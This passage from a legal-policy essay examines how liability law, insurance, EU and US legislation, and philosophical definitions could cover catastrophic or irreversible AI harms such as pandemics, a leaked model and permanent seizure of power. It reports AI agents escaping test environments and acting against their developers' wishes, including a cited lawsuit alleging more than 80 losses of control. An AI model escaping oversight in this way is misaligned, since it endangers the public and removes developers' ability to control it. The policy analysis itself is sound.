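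Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that it should have the main role because liability makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. An advantage of his plan is that regulators don't need to know in advance which precautions work. But it relies heavily on courts to estimate a risk that regulators also find hard to estimate.

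Weil's plan would apply strict liability to small accidents as well, so it does not need a legal threshold for catastrophe. But the court would still have to describe the catastrophe it is charging for and put a value on it. In principle, that value could include a loss that is neither injury nor property damage, such as a population's permanent loss of the power to remove its government. Agencies have no standard figure for that power like the one they have for a life.

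### Compulsory insurance with a limit

Trout would instead copy the nuclear industry's system of strict liability, compulsory insurance and a liability cap. Victims could claim only against the developer of the model, even if another company had deployed it. The scheme would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them.

Compulsory insurance turns a distant, uncertain cost into a premium that the developer must pay every year. It also gives someone outside the company a reason to examine the risk. Because insurers would have few past disasters to learn from, Trout expects them to study how accidents might happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules. They would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would have less reason to compete by ignoring danger.

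The nuclear industry offers some evidence that this can work. Its insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and one of them requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. After one utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the matter to the company's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

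Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful. On a $200 billion policy, the insurer's expected payment for the $10 trillion disaster would be $2 billion, and the premium would have to be at least that much. The developer would still bear only 2 percent of the expected loss, up from 1 percent.

But doing less may be the right response. If a model has an expected loss of $100 billion and brings society $20 billion in benefits, the company should not release it, however careful it is. Trout argues that frontier AI's wider benefits justify keeping premiums affordable, but this assumes those benefits outweigh the risk that premiums don't cover. He leaves that risk to government, through reinsurance or a promise to cover the excess, so taxpayers would bear it.

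*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats civilian nuclear power as the closest precedent for frontier AI, though it concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. Insurers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but they can't yet do this with much confidence for an AI system that writes software, runs laboratories and negotiates contracts.

Trout's plan depends more on a definition of catastrophe than the other liability plans do, because the definition determines which accidents its special rules cover. Trout's possible criteria include amounts of money, particular technical failures, help with weapons of mass destruction and damage to critical infrastructure. Including near misses would let the rules apply before a disaster, but lawyers could argue for years about whether an event like the Hugging Face break-in "easily could have" been catastrophic.

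A criterion based on technical failure could cover a loss of control that hurt nobody, but the insurer would owe nothing unless somebody proved a loss that could be valued in money. The plan might therefore classify a non-physical catastrophe correctly but require no payment for it.

### Victims in other countries

National insurance schemes do little for victims abroad. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's freely available model, and the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice. Tran points out that the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but nobody has settled whether the American company is responsible too. The patients might also live in a country with few insurers and slow courts.

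Tran looks at existing international schemes that could serve as models.

| Existing scheme | How it helps | Difficulty in applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine injury programmes | A fund pays injured people without deciding who was at fault | Vaccines protect public health, but AI development is mostly commercial, so the public might bear the losses while companies keep the profits |
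| The International Monetary Fund | Governments pool money and act together in a financial crisis | Rival governments, especially the United States and China, may not trust each other enough |
| Nuclear liability treaties | The plant's operator pays first, and public funds add more | The "operator" could be the model's developer or a small company that adapted it and has little money |

Tran recommends some mix of strict liability, shared funds and clear rules on who pays, but deliberately proposes no particular institution. That caution seems justified, because governments would first have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident", and a country with no large AI companies might reasonably refuse to pay for accidents at foreign ones.

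One advantage of a no-fault fund over a lawsuit is that its founders can set a payment for unusual kinds of loss without finding a market price. For example, they could set a sum for each day that an AI failure leaves someone without electricity. Two of Tran's examples of slow harm, cultural erosion and a decline in the reliability of shared knowledge, are much harder to cover because they are spread across millions of people and nobody can say exactly when they began or who caused them.

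### What European law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. One defence, available in most cases, is to prove that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which could matter a good deal for frontier AI.

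The directive lets individual people, but not companies, claim for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property that people use only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

Under the directive, a family can claim if a faulty AI assistant deletes its photographs, but a company can't claim for deleted customer records. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not in themselves create liability.

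The directive lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. It also drops a provision of the 1985 law that let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. The directive therefore contains no definition of catastrophe. Removing the cap does not ensure that claimants are paid in full, because a company that owes €500 billion can still go bankrupt.

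The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people who sued on the basis of fault by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law recognised, which in many countries includes discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement.

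The proposal would not have helped much with a non-physical catastrophe, since national courts would still have had to recognise the loss and put a monetary value on it. But its withdrawal left the EU's new liability rules for AI covering only injury and damage to property or data.

### The American bills of autumn 2026

According to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. Experts she cites doubt that existing American law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes.

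Two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, introduced a bill to fill part of that gap. Under the bill, both developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026).

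A recklessness standard would be weaker than Weil's rule because recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead. He also warned that some criminal laws on hacking require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders.

Hawley's examples of harm were agents crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank so that customers can't get their money. The bank example matters because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. A clear federal right to sue could cover such losses without needing a definition of catastrophe.

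Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A framework for catastrophic risks has to establish which risks are catastrophic, while a rule about who may sue can apply to any harm a claimant proves.

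The broadest description of harm is in another bill, which Hawley sponsors with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, these could include a loss of control and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", so an incident could occur without anyone dying or losing property. A testing programme can use a definition that covers losses with no price, but a court awarding damages could not.

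### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats danger to the public as the main harm. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, and lost control of its agents more than 80 times. It argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from such experiments.

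Part of the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The rest alleges a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but neither claim requires the state to prove a catastrophe or to show that the employees are right.

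Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies the state wants:

- orders to stop the unlawful practices and abate, or remove, the nuisance
- a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits from the violations.

The penalties might be tiny. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each customer who received a misleading promise about safety. Making the defendants surrender profits might not add much, since the state would have to connect those profits to the unlawful conduct.

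The nuisance claim is more useful for harms without a price, because a court can order a company to remove a danger without deciding how much the public has lost. In an earlier California case, courts found that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes. The companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, mostly to deal with the hazard. A judge could similarly require OpenAI to isolate its test systems and monitor its agents. If copies of a dangerous model had already spread, the company might have to pay for defences against it.

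OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI developer has found. The company also said it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state disputes how open the company has been. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

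The suit that Platkin LLP filed for four nonprofit groups also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. It seeks an injunction rather than damages against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants can use that law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The groups must therefore show such a loss before a court can consider their claim that the companies are endangering everyone.

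## Applying the standards to AI outcomes that close off future choices

Liability law is poorly suited to losses that have no price. One such loss is the loss of future choices, which philosophers have tried to define. Their definitions depend on what people can still do after the harm, not on the number of deaths or the financial cost.

### Losing humanity's potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This is a very high bar. Bostrom classed a ten-year tyranny like Nazi Germany's as "endurable", meaning that humanity could eventually recover, not that it would be acceptable.

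In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Humans might die out, survive but never rebuild civilisation, or live in an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation continues in a terrible form. A faction's permanent rule over the whole world could be such a dystopia. Permanent rule over one country would probably not count, though the people there would have lost just as much.

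"Potential" is also hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of falling before humans die out. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship hasn't reduced it. Greaves therefore prefers expected value, the average of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the dictatorship falls and 2 if it lasts. The best possible future is still worth 100, but the expected value is about 3.

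A legal definition needs a similar adjustment, because if a statute applied only when recovery was impossible, a defendant could always describe some unlikely way to recover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future through ordinary competition, without any dictator. People now influence governments and companies partly through explicit choices such as voting, and partly because those institutions need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions that keep people in charge will fall behind, and the rest will have less reason to do what people want. Pressure from one area could also defeat efforts to resist in another, as when companies use their profits from automation to lobby against laws that protect human jobs.

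Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

The historical evidence on governments is mixed. Several oil states that barely tax their citizens also give them little say, whereas Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway's government still needed people to run the country, and AI might remove that dependence. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

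### The American law on setbacks to civilisation

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a US federal statute in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security), comes close to the philosophers' idea. It covers the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. A worldwide regime that ended political choice could plausibly count as a setback, but permanent control of one country probably isn't global enough.

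The act defines "existential risk" more narrowly than philosophers do, covering only human extinction. Under the act, an unrecoverable dystopia would therefore be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The act also defines a "catastrophic incident", which can include a disaster that severely disrupts "government functions". This definition would not obviously cover a faction that took power permanently, since its government might still function well.

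Congress could use such broad terms because they have few legal consequences. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment of these risks and report to Congress every ten years. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Construction*, the act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no other new powers. The first report was due in December 2023, so the next is due in December 2033.

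The research organisation RAND carried out the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It lists "human disempowerment" among the possible consequences of AI and calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. For the other five hazards, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes, it lists ways to improve response and recovery. For AI it calls this "not applicable", on the grounds that nobody knows enough about how a catastrophe would unfold. It does suggest keeping the ability to modify AI systems or roll them back, but a developer loses that ability once its model has spread.

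### The three cases under the main tests

The table below applies the main tests to the pandemic, the spread model and the permanent hold on power. It leaves out technical limits on a law's subject, so the pandemic doesn't fail the nuclear test just because there was no reactor, but it keeps limits on the kind of loss each law covers.

| Test | Pandemic | Spread model | Permanent power |
|---|---|---|---|
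| US nuclear damage test (1968) | Yes: far more than five people die or go to hospital | No: nobody is hurt and no property has lost value | No: nobody is hurt and no property has lost value |
| European chemical accident reports | Yes: one death is enough | Partly: some harmless escapes count, but only of listed substances | No: the listed services do not include elections |
| Duty of prevention | Probably, though the 2001 articles leave out a later decision to use a weapon | Doubtful: any harm depends on what someone later decides to do | No: the harm is not physical and stays in one country |
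| Principle 15 and the ecocide proposal | Probably not: they protect the environment | No: nothing threatens the environment | No: nothing threatens the environment |
| Irreparable harm in American courts | Yes, if someone sues in time and shows that the harm is likely | Yes before the leak; afterwards an order cannot reach every copy | Possibly: a lost vote is irreparable, but an early claim may seem remote |
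| Damages | Yes, but the company could pay only a fraction | No: nobody has a loss to claim for | No: the loss has no accepted price |
| Germany's 2021 climate ruling | Not relevant: the state's ordinary duty to protect life applies | No: no law is using up a limited stock of freedom | Close: future freedom counts, but there is no budget to measure it by |
| California's SB 53 | Yes: expert-level help with a biological weapon and over 50 deaths | Partly: the risk counts, but the leak need not be reported until someone is hurt | No: no deaths, no $1 billion loss and no listed cause |
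| EU "serious incident" | Yes: one death is enough | Probably not: no listed harm has happened | Possibly: large-scale breaches of fundamental rights count |
| EU code of practice | Yes: companies must assess help with biological weapons | Yes: stolen weights require a report | Only if the company decides that its model poses this risk |
| US act of 2022 | Yes: severe global pandemics are a listed example | Perhaps, as a threat | Only if it is worldwide |
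| Bostrom's and Ord's definitions | Probably not: humanity would recover | No: humanity still has its potential | Yes, if it is worldwide |

The pandemic meets every test that counts deaths but not the philosophers' definitions, while a worldwide hold on power meets those definitions but none of the tests. Neither approach is mistaken. A legislature has good reason to prevent several million deaths even if civilisation would recover from them, and the danger is real enough to plan for. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

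The standards apply most unevenly to the spread model, because lawmakers have not agreed on whether losing control of something dangerous is itself a harm or only a step towards one. The rules that come closest to covering such a loss of control require someone to report an escape.

### Harm without damage, and without a date

Lawmakers have good reason to require physical damage or financial loss. Both leave evidence, and under a rule against "loss of freedom", any unpopular law could count as a catastrophe.

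But some laws already protect political choice even when no one is hurt. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, in force since 2012, lists illegal ways of taking or keeping power, including coups, an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing a fair election, and constitutional changes that infringe the principles of democratic change of government. The African Union has suspended several countries after coups. It has done much less about presidents who rewrote constitutions to stay in office, which is closer to how a careful faction would probably proceed. Getting other governments to act on the harm is therefore harder than defining it.

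California's requirement of a single incident is a separate obstacle, because a faction that takes over one ministry at a time may never cause an identifiable incident. The wording in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which added up harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", would remove this obstacle, since the faction is carrying out a plan.

That wording wouldn't help with gradual disempowerment, which nobody plans. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent or defining event. Thousands of companies might each replace staff for ordinary commercial reasons, and no court could identify the one that went too far.

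The best reply comes from climate law. The International Court of Justice accepted that many sources can together cause significant harm and placed the duty to prevent it on states. However, courts can measure emissions in tonnes but have no similar unit for human influence.

One possible measure is the share of national income that goes to workers, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share falls by nine-tenths, to 6 percent. Their total pay would be unchanged, so a court looking for a financial loss would find none despite the fall in that share.

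The figure would still be a poor basis for liability, because a country could pay every citizen a dividend from AI profits and remain a healthy democracy, or keep everyone employed under a dictatorship. The figure would work better as a warning sign that requires a government to investigate.

### No baseline and no agreed time for recovery

Environmental liability law measures damage by comparing nature's condition with a baseline, the condition it would have been in without the damage. For a permanent hold on power, the obvious baseline is the series of governments people would otherwise have chosen, which nobody can know.

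A court can avoid this problem by comparing procedures instead of results. It would ask whether people could replace their government before the change and whether they still can. That means checking whether elections take place on time, whether serious opponents can stand, and whether a government that loses leaves office. A country that moves from a president to a prime minister would pass, because its people can still change who governs them. This comparison doesn't help people who never had a lawful way to replace their government.

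Even with a baseline, somebody must decide how long a loss has to last to count as irreversible. Greaves points out that an observer just after a takeover could not be certain it was permanent. Portugal's dictatorship began in 1926 and fell in 1974, and someone judging it in 1950 could only have guessed whether it would end.

A legislature can define an outcome as irreversible if it has at least a chosen probability of lasting for a chosen period. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has a 90 percent chance of lasting 10 years, a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 and a 37 percent chance of lasting 100. It would meet a test of "more likely than not to last 50 years", even though it is not certain to be permanent.

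The choice of period is partly moral. A 50-year test would exclude Portugal's dictatorship, although someone who was 20 when it began was about 68 when it ended. A ten-year test would include it, along with the decade of tyranny that Bostrom classed as endurable. The shorter period is better for most laws, which have to protect people alive now as well as humanity's distant future.

Past dictatorships may also make recovery look more likely than it is. Portugal's dictatorship fell because army officers turned against it. If AI systems did those officers' work, a future regime might not have to fear such a revolt. A court that relied on how long past dictatorships lasted would then underestimate the danger.

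### When the court is part of what is lost

A faction with permanent power would probably control the judges who were supposed to rule against it. Even without abolishing the courts, it could replace the officials who carry out judgments with AI systems that obey only the government, and then ignore any ruling it disliked.

A court outside a country can sometimes protect that country's institutions. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges, which would have removed more than a third of them. The European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change while it considered the case, to prevent serious and irreparable damage, and Poland let the judges return. The court used the irreparable harm test to protect an institution rather than a person, a forest or a sum of money.

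The order worked because the Polish government had no power over the European judges, and because Poland had a lot to lose from a serious break with the EU. A faction that ruled a large military power would have less reason to obey. Outside courts are therefore most useful early, while the government still needs other countries and its own officials. A legal rule should apply to a step that a court can still stop, such as putting the police under AI systems that a single office controls. If the rule applies only once the faction refuses to hold an election, a court may be too late to stop it.

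### Restrictions can close options too

Officials might try to stop people misusing copies of the leaked model by monitoring every computer that could run it. That monitoring might give a faction much of what it would need to hold power permanently, because the faction could later use it to find and stop its opponents.

Precaution can also lock in ordinary mistakes, and Willis and colleagues count lost benefits from precautionary measures as a risk in their own right.

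The usual safeguard is an expiry date, so that a restriction ends unless officials renew it. This is helpful but weak, because renewal can become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. A stronger rule would require a different body, such as the legislature, to approve each renewal, and would make the officials who want the power prove they still need it. It would also require them to dismantle equipment such as monitoring systems when the power ends, since a system that is only switched off can easily be switched on again.

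### The precision that criminal law demands

AI risk is hard to describe as precisely as a criminal law requires. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can usually specify how a nuclear or aerospace system might fail, but not how the most advanced AI might. It also reports no consensus on the best way to model the risks. A developer accused of "creating a substantial risk of lock-in" could fairly reply that no expert could have said which risks counted as substantial.

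Lawmakers could avoid this problem by keeping the broad definition out of criminal law and punishing only specific acts, such as publishing a model's weights in violation of a court order, hiding a loss of control from the regulator, or disabling a legally required shutdown system. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the person knowingly did the act. The broad definition would matter earlier, when a court or regulator decided whether to issue the order.

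A short list of offences will miss methods that nobody has thought of. This gap is easier to accept if civil orders can cover it, because someone who receives an order knows exactly what to stop doing. However, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) calls the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI risk uncertain.

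### "Functional equivalence"

*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes a reversibility test specifically for AI. The paper compares four sets of rules and guidance, including the EU AI Act and the OECD's framework for reporting incidents. Duseja argues that these work well for harms that officials can detect, trace to someone and largely repair, but that they also need an explicit threshold for when repair is not enough.

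He calls harm "effectively irreversible" if nobody can feasibly restore what was lost to "functional equivalence" within "governance-relevant time horizons". This definition avoids two common problems. It doesn't require restoring every detail, so a city that rebuilt its lost property records from lawyers' copies would have reversed the harm. It also doesn't treat a harm as reversible just because there is a remote chance of recovery.

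The definition's weak point is that someone has to decide what an institution's function is. Suppose a faction keeps parliament, the courts and regular elections, but uses AI to identify every serious opponent and quietly keep them off the ballot. An official checking whether the institutions still operate would find that they all do, but voters would say that elections had lost their main function because they could no longer remove the government. The definition would be safer if it required comparing what the affected people could do with an institution before and after the change.

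"Governance-relevant time horizons" is also too vague to apply without a specified number of years. A minister might take it to mean the four years until the next election, while a climate scientist might take it to mean a century.

Duseja then assigns different kinds of harm to different remedies:

- ordinary repair and compensation for product harms that people can reverse
- strict liability for irreversible product harms that stay local
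- precautionary design rules for irreversible product harms that spread through society
- economic policy for job losses caused by AI that works as intended.

The model whose copies have spread fits under the precautionary design rules, which include traceable human oversight and records of where content came from. Those rules would do little about copies already in circulation, because users could remove many of the required features. The permanent hold on power doesn't fit any of the four. The faction's surveillance system works as its owner intended, so the product hasn't failed, and the harm isn't unemployment.

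Duseja designed the scheme for misinformation, defamation and job losses. Lawmakers could add a fixed period to the definition and use it without the rest of the scheme.

### When a number replaces a purpose

Even a careful definition can stop serving its purpose. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls this the "governance misspecification problem". Lawmakers often can't write their real aim into a rule, so they use a proxy, which is easier to check and usually goes with that aim. For example, a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit is a proxy for safe driving. It forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

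Changes in technology or behaviour can mean that a proxy no longer matches its aim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so they did not count as in orbit. In 1992 the US Congress wrote detailed rules for digital recorders but excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When a company began selling a portable MP3 player that copied music from computers, a court held that the rules did not cover it.

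Death counts and dollar losses are also proxies for harm that a society would struggle to absorb, and they have been reasonably good ones. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country and keep it usually had to kill people or threaten to, so a death count would have caught many of the worst cases. If AI lets a faction rule without the cooperation of soldiers and clerks, the faction may not need to kill anyone. Death counts would then become a less reliable measure of such harm as AI improved, even if the law stayed the same.

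The institute recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating each rule's purpose in its text. Stating the purpose is the least useful of these here, because it can help a judge choose between two meanings of an unclear word, but "more than 50 people" is already clear. Regular review would help more, as long as a named official must carry it out and can change the units as well as the amounts.

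Replacing the number with a statement of purpose would bring back the vagueness that led California to drop "mass casualties". A better definition would probably keep a number for deaths and add a separate test for losses that the number doesn't cover.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. It combines a minimum level of severity with a reversibility test. Meeting its terms would trigger a reporting requirement and allow a court to issue a temporary order, but would not make anyone guilty of a crime.

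As an illustration only, "severe irreversible harm" could be defined as a change that is both severe and irreversible, judged against what would otherwise have happened. A change is severe if it (a) kills or permanently disables at least 1,000 people; (b) deprives most adults in a country of an effective opportunity, which they had before, to replace their government by a regular and lawful procedure; or (c) leaves beyond anyone's control a tool that creates a substantial risk of (a) or (b). A change is irreversible if it will more likely than not last at least ten years, despite all lawful and affordable efforts to restore the earlier condition or one that gives the people affected the same practical abilities.

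The figure of 1,000 is as arbitrary as California's 50, and a legislature could choose another. The clause handles the three test cases and several others as follows.

| Case | Result | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic | Caught by (a) | Yes |
| The spread model | Caught by (c) | Yes, if tests show that the risk is substantial |
| The permanent hold on power | Caught by (b) | Yes |
| A rogue agent destroys $2 billion of stock, which the owners replace within a year | Not caught | Yes: ordinary liability can deal with it |
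| Self-driving cars kill 1,000 people but prevent 5,000 other deaths | Not caught, because fewer people die than otherwise would | Yes |
| A company publishes a model that finds software flaws, and it helps defenders much more than attackers | Caught by (c) if the remaining risk is substantial | Probably not: (c) gives the benefits too little weight |
| Officials delay a medical model for safety tests, and 1,000 patients die who would have lived | Arguably caught by (a) | Not if the delay was prudent when they ordered it |
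| People gradually lose influence while elections continue | Probably missed | No: nobody can say when the elections stopped being effective |
| A one-party state uses AI to make revolt impossible | Missed | No: its people lose their last means of changing the government |

The two conditions limit each other. A party that lost an election might claim that AI-written propaganda had deprived voters of an "effective opportunity". But it would also have to show that the effect would probably last ten years, which is hard when the next election is four years away.

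The clause could exclude the flaw-finding model and the prudent delay by requiring a court to weigh benefits against harm. But a company could then cite benefits that might appear many years later, which is also a problem with the proposed crime of ecocide. A narrower exception, for benefits that are direct and already measurable, would probably exclude both cases and little else.

The one-party state is harder to cover. Its citizens never had a lawful way to replace their government, so under the clause they have lost nothing. But even autocrats have needed enough soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and those people's ability to refuse limited the government's power. A drafter could protect that ability by removing the words "regular and lawful", but the clause would then also protect the possibility of revolution, and few governments would vote for that.
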